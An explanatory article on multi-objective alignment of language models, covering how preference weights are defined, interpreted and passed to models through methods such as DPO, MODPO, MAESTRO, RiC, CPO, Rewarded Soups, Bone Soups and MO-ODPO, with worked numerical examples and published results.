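# Making a language model's outputs reflect a requested trade-off between objectives

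## Preference weights and what it means to match them

Multi-objective alignment trains language models to serve several goals at once, in proportions that a user or developer chooses. Typical goals are helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They conflict; for example, a model that answers every question in full will also answer the ones it should refuse. Developers measure each goal, or objective, with a reward model, which is a separate model trained to score responses to prompts. A response's scores on all the objectives form its reward vector, r. The requested proportions are the preference weights, w, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Linear scalarization combines the scores and weights into a single number, the weighted sum w·r. If harmlessness has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness has a weight of 0.3, a response that scores 1 on harmlessness and 2 on helpfulness gets 0.7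 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked one seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" three times, changing only the weights stated in the prompt. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed game from rabbits to moose and bear and recommended hunting as an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, it gave a shorter list and advised checking local laws and getting the proper licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused in one sentence.

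There is no single best model, because improving on one objective can lower the score on another. Researchers therefore treat each model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and compare policies by their average score on each objective. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of average scores that no achievable policy dominates. Its extent depends on how much the objectives conflict. On BeaverTails, a dataset built around harmful questions, Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models put two responses in the same order only 26% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For summaries of Reddit posts, the quality and faithfulness reward models agreed 44% of the time, which is close to chance and left little trade-off to trace.

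### What training on a weighted sum aims at

The standard way to train a model on such scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a reference model, usually one that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples. People compare pairs of its responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy to raise the average of

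r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call the penalty crucial for keeping responses varied and for preventing over-optimization, where training raises the policy's scores but lowers the actual quality of its responses.

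With several objectives, w·r takes the place of r and the rest stays as it was. The problem then has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(w·r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. So the ideal policy reweights the reference model's responses, giving each one a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(weighted score / β).

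How strongly the ideal policy responds to the weights depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model always either refuses the hunting question or answers it in full, with equal probability. The refusal scores (1, 0) on harmlessness and helpfulness, and the full answer scores (0, 1). With weights (0.7, 0.3) and β = 0.2, the odds in favor of refusing are exp(0.4 / 0.2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the ideal policy refuses 88% of the time. With β = 1, it refuses only 60% of the time. Even with all the weight on harmlessness, the β = 1 policy would give the full answer in 27% of cases. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, so the weak response to the weights at β = 1 comes from the strong KL penalty, not from training error.

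Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without the reinforcement learning step. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation for one objective. Solve the formula above for the reward, and the result is r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Put that into the Bradley–Terry model, and Z(x) cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference model and a labelled pair, with y⁺ the better response and y⁻ the worse:

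loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Each pair pushes the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down. At the start the policy equals the reference, the two terms cancel, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The push weakens as the gap between the responses widens, so a pair that the policy already separates by a wide margin hardly changes it. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. The label also doesn't record how much better the preferred response is, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reported results similar to or better than those of PPO-based RLHF with almost no tuning.

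### One model per weighting

Both recipes fix a single w, so the finished model serves only that weighting. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) handles this by training a separate model for each set of weights. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues measured 102 GPU hours for eleven weightings, or a bit over nine GPU hours per model. That is manageable for a seven-billion-parameter model with two objectives. But a grid with the same steps of one tenth has 66 weightings for three objectives and 286 for four, and somebody has to store and serve all those models.

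Zhou and colleagues reduced the compute needed for each run with a method called MODPO. It trains with a DPO-style loss on the labelled pairs for one objective and corrects for the others with a margin computed from their reward models. If the better response on the chosen objective is also better on the rest, the loss requires a wider gap between the two responses. If it is worse on the rest, a narrower or even reversed gap is enough. In theory, the result is the MORLHF optimum for that w. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours in the safety experiments, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF, and 9.4 in long-form question answering, compared with 34.0. Across six weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, scored by pretrained reward models instead of human judges, the MODPO front was at least as good as the MORLHF one. MORLHF was still slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because refusal is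 easy to learn through reinforcement learning.

The saving is only a constant factor, and the number of models does not change. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of multi-objective extensions of DPO, and adds that PPO is unstable as well as compute-intensive. These problems have led to interest in preference-conditioned policies, which are single models that take the weights as an input along with the prompt.

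### Prices or a target

A user's request for weights of (0.5, 0.5) has two interpretations in the literature, regardless of how many models are used, and these interpretations can differ greatly.

In the formulas above, the weights determine how much a point on each objective counts, and the best response is the one with the highest w·r. Equal weights mean that one point on the first objective counts as much as one point on the second, but the two scores need not be equal. If helpfulness is easy to raise and harmlessness is hard to raise, equal weights should produce a lot of helpfulness.

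Other researchers treat the weights w as a target direction, so the scores themselves should be in the same ratio as the weights. This idea was used before it was applied to language models. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) defines its solution as the point where the Pareto front crosses a ray determined by the weights. Because that work minimizes losses, an objective with twice the weight should have half the loss. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language model rewards. Their method, MOC, is stricter because it penalizes the squared distance between the average reward vector and w itself. They state explicitly that, for control, a higher reward is not always a better outcome.

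Suppose the Pareto front is a quarter-ellipse with scores r1 = 2 cos θ and r2 = sin θ, for θ from 0 to 90 degrees, and a user requests weights w = (0.5, 0.5). If the weights are coefficients in a weighted sum, the best point maximizes cos θ + 0.5 sin θ. This occurs at tan θ = 0.5, where the scores are (1.79, 0.45). If the weights instead specify the direction of the score vector, the two scores must be equal, so tan θ = 2 and the scores are (0.89, 0.89). The weighted sum at this balanced point is 0.89, a fifth below the maximum of 1.12. But at the point that maximizes the sum, the first score is four times the second, which a user who asked for "half and half" might reasonably consider a miss. To reach the balanced point by maximizing a weighted sum, the user would have to request (0.2, 0.8).

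If a developer halves the scale of r1 to bring the two reward models into the same range, the front becomes a quarter circle. On a circle, the point with the highest w·r lies exactly in the direction of w, so the two meanings give the same point for every choice of weights. At equal weights this is the 45-degree point, which is (1.41, 0.71) in the old units. Both answers have changed, even though the user's request and the set of achievable responses are the same as before.

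Shifting r1's zero point by adding 1 to every score raises the weighted sum by the same amount everywhere, so its maximum stays where it was. But the equal-ratio point moves to the end of the front, where the old r1 was 0.

| Change to r1 | Weights as prices | Weights as a direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.79, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.89) |
| Halved | (1.41, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71) |
| Raised by 1 | (1.79, 0.45) | (0, 1) |

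All points in the table are in the original units, for w = (0.5, 0.5). The last row is a practical worry because comparisons between responses cannot determine where a reward's zero is. Zhou and colleagues restate a result from the DPO paper that two reward functions imply the same human choices and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A ratio of two such scores therefore means little until someone sets the zero of each by convention. Reading the weights as prices also needs a convention, but only for scale.

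Which method looks better in an experiment also depends on how the weights are read. He et al. illustrate MOC on a toy task in which an agent spends its time fishing or gathering wood and earns one point per item. They trained nine agents by PPO on weighted sums, with weights from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and found that one objective tended to dominate. MOC's single model landed near the ray for each weighting. This is a clear win for MOC if the weights specify a target direction, but it is weaker evidence that the other agents failed to maximize their weighted sums. An agent dividing a fixed amount of time between two activities probably faces a nearly straight front, and on a straight front, nearly all weights make it optimal to specialize.

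In practice, the rescaling often happens inside the training code. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) work out what two common procedures optimize. Suppose an objective has weight w, and its reward has average J and standard deviation σ. Adding up the weighted rewards and then normalizing the total optimizes the sum of w × J, as the user would expect. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them optimizes the sum of (w/σ) × J. A reward with twice the standard deviation therefore gets half the effective weight, which is the same effect as halving r1.

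They also argue that correlation between rewards distorts the weights further. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, the variation shared by the two rewards is counted twice in the sum, and a modest weight on length has more effect than it should. By their measure, the effective weights in their tool-use experiments pointed 10 degrees away from the stated ones with two rewards and 21 degrees away with four. Their correction removes the shared variation before applying the weights, but it can fail badly. In a mathematics task, the rewards for correctness and formatting had a correlation of about 0.98. The correction changed the stated weights of 1.0 and 0.3 to 2.94 and −2.01, and training reduced the formatting reward from 0.67 to 0.13. Whatever the theory behind the correction, a user who asks for a little of something and gets a model trained to avoid it has good reason to complain.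 Treating the weights as exchange rates between rewards on a stated scale is at least predictable.

### Trade-offs that weighted sums skip

Even with scales settled, some fronts contain points that no weighted sum can select. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) argued geometrically that the method finds points from all parts of the front only if the front is convex. For scores to be maximized, this means that the front bulges outward. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the geometry in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. With two objectives, the weights fix the slope of a straight line, and the maximum is the first achievable point the line touches as it moves in from beyond the front. The line can rest on a bulge or across the two rims of a dent, but no slope lets it touch the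 bottom of the dent.

A third possible response to the hunting question is a cautious answer that scores (0.4, 0.4). Neither the refusal at (1, 0) nor the full answer at (0, 1) dominates it, but no weighted sum selects it. With weights that sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of the two extremes gets at least 0.5. Other ways of combining scores can select it. The weighted Chebyshev scalarization judges a point by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, and *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that it can reach the whole front, even where the front is not convex. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the largest weighted shortfall is 0.3 for the cautious answer and 0.5 for each extreme, so this method selects the cautious answer.

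How much this matters for language models is less clear than the geometry suggests, because a policy can randomize, whereas an engineer must pick one bridge design. Refusing half the time and answering in full the other half gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than the cautious answer's on both objectives. Lee and colleagues show that if the available policies include all such mixtures, the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning it has no dents, though they concede that this is an idealization for any one network. Lu and colleagues think the problem is especially serious in online reinforcement learning, because the relation between a network's parameters and its average scores is highly irregular. They can both be right, since Lee and colleagues consider all conceivable policies, while Lu and colleagues consider the ones that training can find.

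Randomizing fills the dent only in the average scores, which is a drawback for individual users. Suppose the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, β = 0.2, and the weights are equal. The KL-regularized optimum then refuses 38% of the time, answers in full 38% of the time, and gives the cautious answer 23% of the time. The average scores are (0.48, 0.48), exactly the one-to-one ratio that a target-direction reading requires, but about three in four users get either a refusal or a full answer.

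Weighted sums also work poorly where the front is straight. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* gives the example of a front that is a single straight line. With equal weights, every point on the line has the same weighted sum, and any small change in the weights moves the optimum to one end. The KL penalty makes this shift smooth, because the optimal probabilities change smoothly with w, but the shift is still steep when β is small.

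On a front that bulges everywhere, each point has its own weights, but evenly spaced weights still produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs, an observation Lee and colleagues credit to Das and Dennis. On the ellipse, raising the first weight from 0 to 0.2 moves the optimum from (0, 1) to (0.89, 0.89). Raising it from 0.8 to 1 moves the optimum from (1.98, 0.12) to (2, 0), about a seventh as far. A user who raised the weight in even steps would therefore see large changes at one end and almost none at the other. Rescaling r1 to make the front a circle reduces the unevenness but doesn't remove it. The step from 0 to 0.2 then covers 14 degrees of arc, while the step from 0.4 to 0.6 covers 23.

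## How the requested weights reach the model

A language model takes text as input, so the simplest way to request a trade-off is to write it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues got three different answers about hunting this way. Other methods convert the weights into target scores and write those in the prompt, or leave the prompt unchanged and adjust the model's parameters. Each method has different requirements and can distort the request in different ways.

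### Weights in the prompt

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, starts each input with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." For every training prompt, it draws a set of weights, writes them into this sentence, samples a response, and uses PPO to raise the weighted score w·r. MO-ODPO, the method in Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues' *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025), uses a plainer prefix, a marked system instruction such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2", with the weights rounded to one decimal place. Its reward models receive only the original prompt and the response, so the requested weights can't influence the individual scores. P-MORL, a forerunner from 2023, used binary weights, so each objective was either on or off.

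The model learns during training to adjust its responses to the requested weights. When Lee and colleagues gave their model the same prompts before reinforcement learning, its responses barely changed with the weights.

MAESTRO's prefix also includes a message that describes each objective and instructs the model to prioritize those with higher weights. It describes harmlessness, for instance, as "avoid harmful, unsafe, or unethical content". Without this message, the front lost coverage at its extremes, and the loss was larger for humor and helpfulness than for harmlessness and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger conflict between humor and helpfulness. But their data suggest a weaker conflict, since the humor and helpfulness reward models agree on the order of two responses 36% of the time, more often than the harmlessness and helpfulness models do. A more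 likely reason is that the word "humor" poorly describes what their humor model rewards. That model is a classifier that favors brief, casual replies over long explanations, and the description of humor in the message instructs the policy to "keep it brief and casual".

A prefix is also only a small part of the input. Lee and colleagues suggest that it has less influence on the response when the prompt is longer, because there is more other text. They offer this as the reason MAESTRO's lead over other methods was widest on BeaverTails, which has longer prompts than their other assistant dataset. Gupta and colleagues concede that stating the weights can guide the outcome but can't guarantee it. In some of their runs, the policy produced only one or two kinds of response, depending on which weights it was trained on, no matter which weights were requested.

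### Target scores in the prompt

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses desired scores instead of weights. *HelpSteer* (2023), which presents a dataset built for the method, describes the steps. Developers train a model on human ratings to predict a response's scores, from 0 to 4, on attributes such as helpfulness, and use that model to label a large set of existing responses. Then they fine-tune a language model to reproduce each response, given the prompt and the labels. The user then supplies the labels they want. The method is still a common baseline, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a version of it with a line in the prompt that lists each attribute and its level.

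This training only teaches the model to imitate responses that carried certain labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in it checks whether new responses have the requested attributes. The paper's remedy, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from the trained model, then trains it to favor those whose scores from a reward model are closest to the requested values.

A user who thinks in weights rather than scores needs a way to convert them. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) provide one in *Rewards-in-Context*, with a method called RiC. They rescale the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. After each training prompt, they then write a marker for each objective, followed by the response's score to one decimal place. Training on both good and bad responses teaches the model what low and high scores look like. Few responses in the original data score well on several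 objectives, so the model then generates more responses, given high target scores. Yang and colleagues discard any response that falls below the 70th percentile on every objective and fine-tune the model on the rest.

The obvious conversion is linear:

target = lowest score + weight × (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose both objectives have scores from −3 to 3. Equal weights then give targets of (0, 0), so the prompt requests a mediocre response even if the model could do better on both objectives. Yang and colleagues found that this conversion gave worse fronts. The one they adopted gives the highest score as the target for any objective with at least an equal share of the weight. For two objectives, one with a smaller weight w gets

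target = lowest score + 2w × (highest score − lowest score)

Weights of (0.8, 0.2) become targets of (3, −0.6), and equal weights become (3, 3). If the objectives conflict, a response with scores of (3, 3) may not exist, and the model has to extrapolate from the examples it has seen.

Yang and colleagues derive these formulas by assuming a set of achievable scores, which determines the front, and finding the targets that maximize a weighted sum over that set. One version assumes a quarter circle, which gives targets of about (1.2, 1.2) for equal weights. The version they adopted starts from a square, where the objectives don't conflict, and lowers the target of the less important objective by a rule of thumb. Both versions produced nearly the same front in experiments. But two methods can produce the same front and still place a given request at different points on it, so the choice of version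 could still affect what a user gets.

The conversion also depends on the most extreme scores in the training data. If a single unusual response raises the maximum score from 3 to 5, the target for a weight of 0.2 goes from −0.6 to 0.2, even though the user's request hasn't changed.

In *Controllable Preference Optimization* (CPO; Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024), users state the levels they want directly, through tags in the prompt such as "Helpfulness: 5". Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on tagged examples and continues with DPO on pairs of responses. CPO ranks the responses in a pair by a weighted sum of contributions, one from each objective. An objective without a tag contributes the response's score p on that objective. An objective with a tag for level c contributes −λ|p − c|, where λ sets the size of the penalty for deviating from c. Suppose a user requests helpfulness at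 level 3 and leaves honesty open, with λ = 1 and both contributions weighted by one half. A response with helpfulness 3 and honesty 4 gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. A response with 5 on both gets 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, so it loses despite scoring higher on both objectives, because CPO penalizes exceeding the requested level as well as falling short of it.

CPO needs a score on every objective for each training response. Gupta and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle, because preference datasets for different objectives usually contain different responses.

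The tags can also have large side effects. Guo and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, with GPT-4 grading the responses from 1 to 10. With the tag "Harmlessness: 5", the model scored 7.30 on resisting attempts to make it misbehave, compared with 3.37 under "Helpfulness: 5". But it scored only 4.09 on ordinary helpfulness questions, compared with 7.11 under the helpfulness tag. Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69 for CPO, the best in their comparison, but they took each objective's score under its own tag, so getting that average requires knowing which kind of question is coming. No single tag gave an average above 6.71, which the strongest DPO variant trained on the same data achieved without tags.

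### Do models read the numbers?

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, argue that using numerical targets is itself a weakness, because language models often handle small differences between numbers poorly. RiC, for example, relies on the model to distinguish a target of 1.2 from one of 1.4. They replace the targets with labels that have no numerical meaning to the model. They first train a set of small neural networks, called utility functions, that each turn a reward vector into a single value. A function's value never falls when a score rises, and the training pushes the functions to differ from one another. For each response in the data, they find the function under which it ranks highest relative to other responses and add that function's index to the prompt. The language model learns what kind of response goes with each index.

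The prompt no longer contains the numbers, but the system still converts a user's weights into target scores, using the range of each reward. The program then selects the function that gives those target scores the highest value. Selection compares raw values, whereas training compares ranks, so a function that gives high values everywhere could be selected for many different requests. Because the library is finite, different requests can also select the same function and produce identical prompts.

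In Cheng and colleagues' user study, 12 people each compared UC-MOA's and RiC's answers to five prompts about being funny or helpful. UC-MOA received 46 of the 60 votes. The preference is clear, but the study can't show that expressing the request as numbers was the problem, because it covers only five pairs of answers and UC-MOA differs from RiC in other ways too.

Methods that put the weights in the prompt vary in how closely their outputs follow them. Gupta and colleagues' policies produced evenly spaced trade-offs in response to weights that differed by 0.1. RiC did worse when *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 11 weightings, only six to eight of which gave points on RiC's front. *Bone Soups* attributes this to the difficulty of teaching fine numerical distinctions through supervised fine-tuning. MO-ODPO and MAESTRO score new responses under the stated weights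 during training, which penalises the model for ignoring them, whereas training a model to imitate labelled examples includes no such check.

### Weights applied to parameters

*Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a way to apply the weights outside the prompt. Developers train one specialist model per objective and average the specialists' parameters in the requested proportions:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

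Here θ₁ is the full list of the first specialist's parameters, and so on. The specialists need the same architecture and starting point, since otherwise a parameter in one model may play a different role from its counterpart in the other. When two networks are fine-tuned from the same starting point, models on the straight line between their parameters often work well too, a property known as linear mode connectivity. This is an empirical pattern, and it does not guarantee which trade-offs the models on the line will achieve.

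A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. For example, if a network outputs the product of two parameters, the settings (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give 0, but their average, (1, 1), gives 1. Moving in a straight line between two specialists' parameters can therefore produce a curve of scores, which may lie above or below the straight line between the specialists' own scores.

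Even a well-behaved curve can miss the best trade-off. Xie, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two parameters, x and y, and these scores:

r1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

With equal weights, the candidates compare as follows.

| Model | (x, y) | r1 | r2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for r1 | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Specialist for r2 | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
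| Average of the specialists | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

The average of the specialists beats both of them, and its scores are better than the average of their scores, (−4, −10). But it is still well short of the optimum, because averaging in the requested proportions ignores how steeply each score falls as y moves away from that score's best value. The second score falls four times as steeply as the first, so a good compromise should keep y closer to the second specialist's value.

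Bone Soups, proposed by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, trains each specialist on a mixture of the objectives. With a mixing parameter of 0.6, one specialist maximizes 0.6 × r1 + 0.4 × r2 and the other maximizes 0.4 × r1 + 0.6 × r2. In the example, the average of the two specialists is about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum. Mixing can also make training more stable. In long-form question answering, a specialist trained on a mixture scored higher on factuality than one trained on factuality alone. The factuality-only specialist reached its limit on drift from the reference model sooner.

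Because the specialists are no longer at the extremes, Bone Soups can't use the requested weights as the proportions of the average, so it solves for proportions that reproduce the request. For a mixing parameter of 0.6 and a request of (1, 0), the solution is 3 times the first specialist minus 2 times the second, which is well outside the segment between them. In the two-parameter example, the merged model is at about (1, 0.06), where r1 is −0.87, while an ordinary specialist would reach the maximum of 0. Bone Soups is therefore much better in the middle of that front but worse at its end. The multipliers also amplify any error in the specialists, though they shrink to 1.75 and −0.75 for a mixing parameter of 0.7, and to 1.33 and −0.33 for 0.8.

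Lee and colleagues found in 2026 that the front of Bone Soups collapses at some settings of the mixing parameter on an assistant task, most severely at 0.6. They don't give a cause, but the large multipliers are a plausible one. They also describe 0.6 as the value the original paper recommends. That is a little unfair, because Xie, Zhang and colleagues selected 0.6 for question answering with a much smaller model and advise choosing the value for each task with a short trial run. But Xie, Zhang and colleagues also call the method robust to this choice, based on tests on question answering and summaries, and that claim doesn't extend to the assistant task.

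Two methods from 2024 keep the idea of combining parameters but train the combination itself. *Panacea* (2024) builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and adds a small trainable update to its weight matrices. Panacea writes each update as a sum of simple components, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Most of these numbers come from training and are the same for all users. The remaining ones, one per objective, are the requested weights times a learned scale:

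update = shared components + scale × (w₁ × component₁ + w₂ × component₂ + …)

This happens in every attention and feed-forward layer. As w changes, the parameters move along a straight line, as in Rewarded Soups. Unlike Rewarded Soups, Panacea draws a new w at each training step and trains the model with the resulting parameters, so it optimizes the intermediate trade-offs directly. Each objective controls only one component per layer, which may limit how much the responses can change.

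Conditional Language Policy (CLP), from Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, also trains on sampled weights. It keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each objective, combines the copies according to w, and shares the remaining parameters across objectives. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLP as placing the weights in the attention layers. The prompt can also include the weights, and Gupta and colleagues cite the CLP paper's finding that using both methods can improve steerability.

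### Costs and rankings

These methods differ in what a provider has to store and do for each request.

| Method | Where the request goes | Models to store | Extra work at generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO, MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | One | A slightly longer prompt |
| SteerLM, RiC, CPO | Target scores in the prompt | One | A slightly longer prompt |
| UC-MOA | Index in the prompt | One | Choosing a utility function |
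| Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups | Average of parameters | One per objective | A merge for each new weighting |
| Panacea | Adapter values | One, with an adapter component per objective in each layer | Setting the adapter values |
| CLP | Parameters, optionally also the prompt | One per objective, partly shared | A merge for each new weighting |

A single user with fixed weights needs to merge the specialists only once, but a public service may receive different weights with each query. Gupta and colleagues argue that merging for every query becomes computationally demanding as the number of objectives grows, even with low-rank adapters. Mixing the specialists' next-token probabilities avoids the merge but requires running all of them for every token.

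Lee and colleagues compared five of these methods on the same seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with five training runs each. The numbers below are hypervolumes, which measure how much of the score space a method's trade-offs dominate. Higher is better, but numbers are only comparable within a column.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humor and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
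|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

MAESTRO is Lee and colleagues' own method. They had to reimplement Panacea, so Panacea's low position is the least certain. They ran Bone Soups with a mixing parameter of 0.7, which avoids the collapse at 0.6, and left out an optional final step that the original method uses.

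Whether RiC or Rewarded Soups performs better depends on the study and the task. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, RiC beat Rewarded Soups on both assistant and summary tasks. In the two later comparisons, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, RiC lost on assistant tasks but won on summaries. According to Yang and colleagues, RiC does better on summaries because the base model already writes faithful ones, an ability that the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning erodes. RiC starts from the base model and can recover this ability by requesting a high faithfulness score.

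How a model learns to respond to the requested weights seems to matter more than whether they arrive as text or as parameters. RiC and MAESTRO both put the weights in the prompt, but they are at opposite ends of the first column. Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO, another prompt method, gave better trade-offs than both RiC and Rewarded Soups with a similar amount of computation.

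## Training on pairs of the model's own responses

MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO) puts the weights in the prompt, as MAESTRO does, but trains with DPO instead of PPO, on pairs of responses the model just generated. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented it at AAAI 2025 as the first use of online DPO with several objectives. Two groups later reran it and got very different results.

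### One training step

For each training prompt, the procedure is:

1. Draw a set of weights at random and round them to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights in front of the prompt.
3. Sample two responses from the current policy.
4. Score both responses on every objective and compute w·r for each.
5. Label the response with the higher w·r as better and the other as worse.
6. Update the policy with the DPO loss on this pair.

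The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its concentration parameter, α, determines where the draws fall. At α = 1, every combination of weights is equally likely. Below 1, draws tend to put most of the weight on one objective, and above 1 they cluster around equal weights. For two objectives, before rounding, the shares are:

| α | One objective gets more than 0.9 | Both get between 0.4 and 0.6 |
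|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

The reference model in the DPO loss is the model from before training, so it was not trained on the weight prefix. Gupta and colleagues found that including the prefix when computing the reference model's probabilities made no difference. They set β to 0.01, which only weakly restrains the trained model from moving away from the reference model. At that value, the loss on a pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31 only when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 100.

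### Why the responses are fresh

The original form of DPO uses a fixed dataset of labelled pairs. As Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, developers usually collect these pairs before training and never update them. The responses often come from a different model, so the policy learns to rank responses that it would rarely write itself. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls this mismatch distribution shift and suggests online DPO as a possible remedy.

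Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much fresh responses help when there is only one reward. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on real user prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges answers to general instructions. DPO raised the model's win rate from 27.3% to 53.2% with responses generated once, before training, and to 83.1% with new responses generated at every step. Both runs used the model's own responses, so the difference comes from the age of the responses and not from another model's style. Refreshing the responses every ten steps gave nearly the same win rate, 81.6%, and on mathematics problems, refreshing them every 100 steps worked as well as generating new ones at every step.

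Sampling during training also helps with several objectives because a fixed dataset offers the same pairs for every request. A model should eventually write very different responses for 90% harmlessness and 90% helpfulness, and online sampling trains it on pairs it currently writes for each request. Because the reward models can score any new response, online sampling also removes the need for a dataset with scores on every objective, a requirement of CPO that Gupta and colleagues objected to.

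The drawback is the time spent generating text. In Gupta and colleagues' setup, one pass over the prompts took about 5.2 hours with MO-ODPO and 4.4 hours with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.8 hours for the supervised fine-tuning in RiC.

### What a label can teach

Suppose the first response in a pair scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.6. If h is the weight on helpfulness, the first response wins when

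0.9h + 0.4(1 − h) > 0.5h + 0.6(1 − h)

This simplifies to 0.6h > 0.2, so the label flips at h = 1/3.

| Helpfulness weight | First response | Second response | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Second |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 | Second |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.56 | First |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.52 | First |

The same two responses thus push the policy in opposite directions depending on the prefix, which teaches it to take the prefix into account.

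If the first response's harmlessness score rose to 0.7, it would be better on both objectives, and its lead would be 0.1 + 0.3h, which is positive for every h. Training on the pair would still teach the model to write better responses, but the preferred response would be the same whatever the prefix contains, so the model would learn nothing about the weights.

The flip point depends on the scale of the scores. If the helpfulness scores in the first example were ten times as large, the label would flip at a helpfulness weight of about 0.05. After rounding, the second response would win only when helpfulness had no weight. Gupta and colleagues therefore rescale every reward to a range of roughly 0 to 1. This may not be enough, because two rewards can have the same range over a whole dataset while one varies much more between responses to the same prompt. That reward will then determine most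 of the labels.

As in ordinary DPO, the label does not reflect the size of the difference. In the table, the first response leads by 0.04 at a helpfulness weight of 0.4 and by 0.28 at 0.8, but DPO treats the two cases identically. This departs from the ideal policy for a weighted sum, because DPO's derivation assumes that labels are partly random and that a slightly better response wins only slightly more than half the time. In MO-ODPO, the response with the higher weighted score always wins.

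In the earlier version of the hunting question, the only responses are a refusal and a full answer, each scoring 1 on one objective and 0 on the other. With β = 0.2, the ideal policy refuses 62% of the time at a harmlessness weight of 0.55 and 88% of the time at 0.7. MO-ODPO labels the refusal as better at both weights, and the loss keeps falling as the model refuses more. If training continued to its limit, the model would switch from always answering to always refusing at a weight of 0.5, instead of changing gradually.

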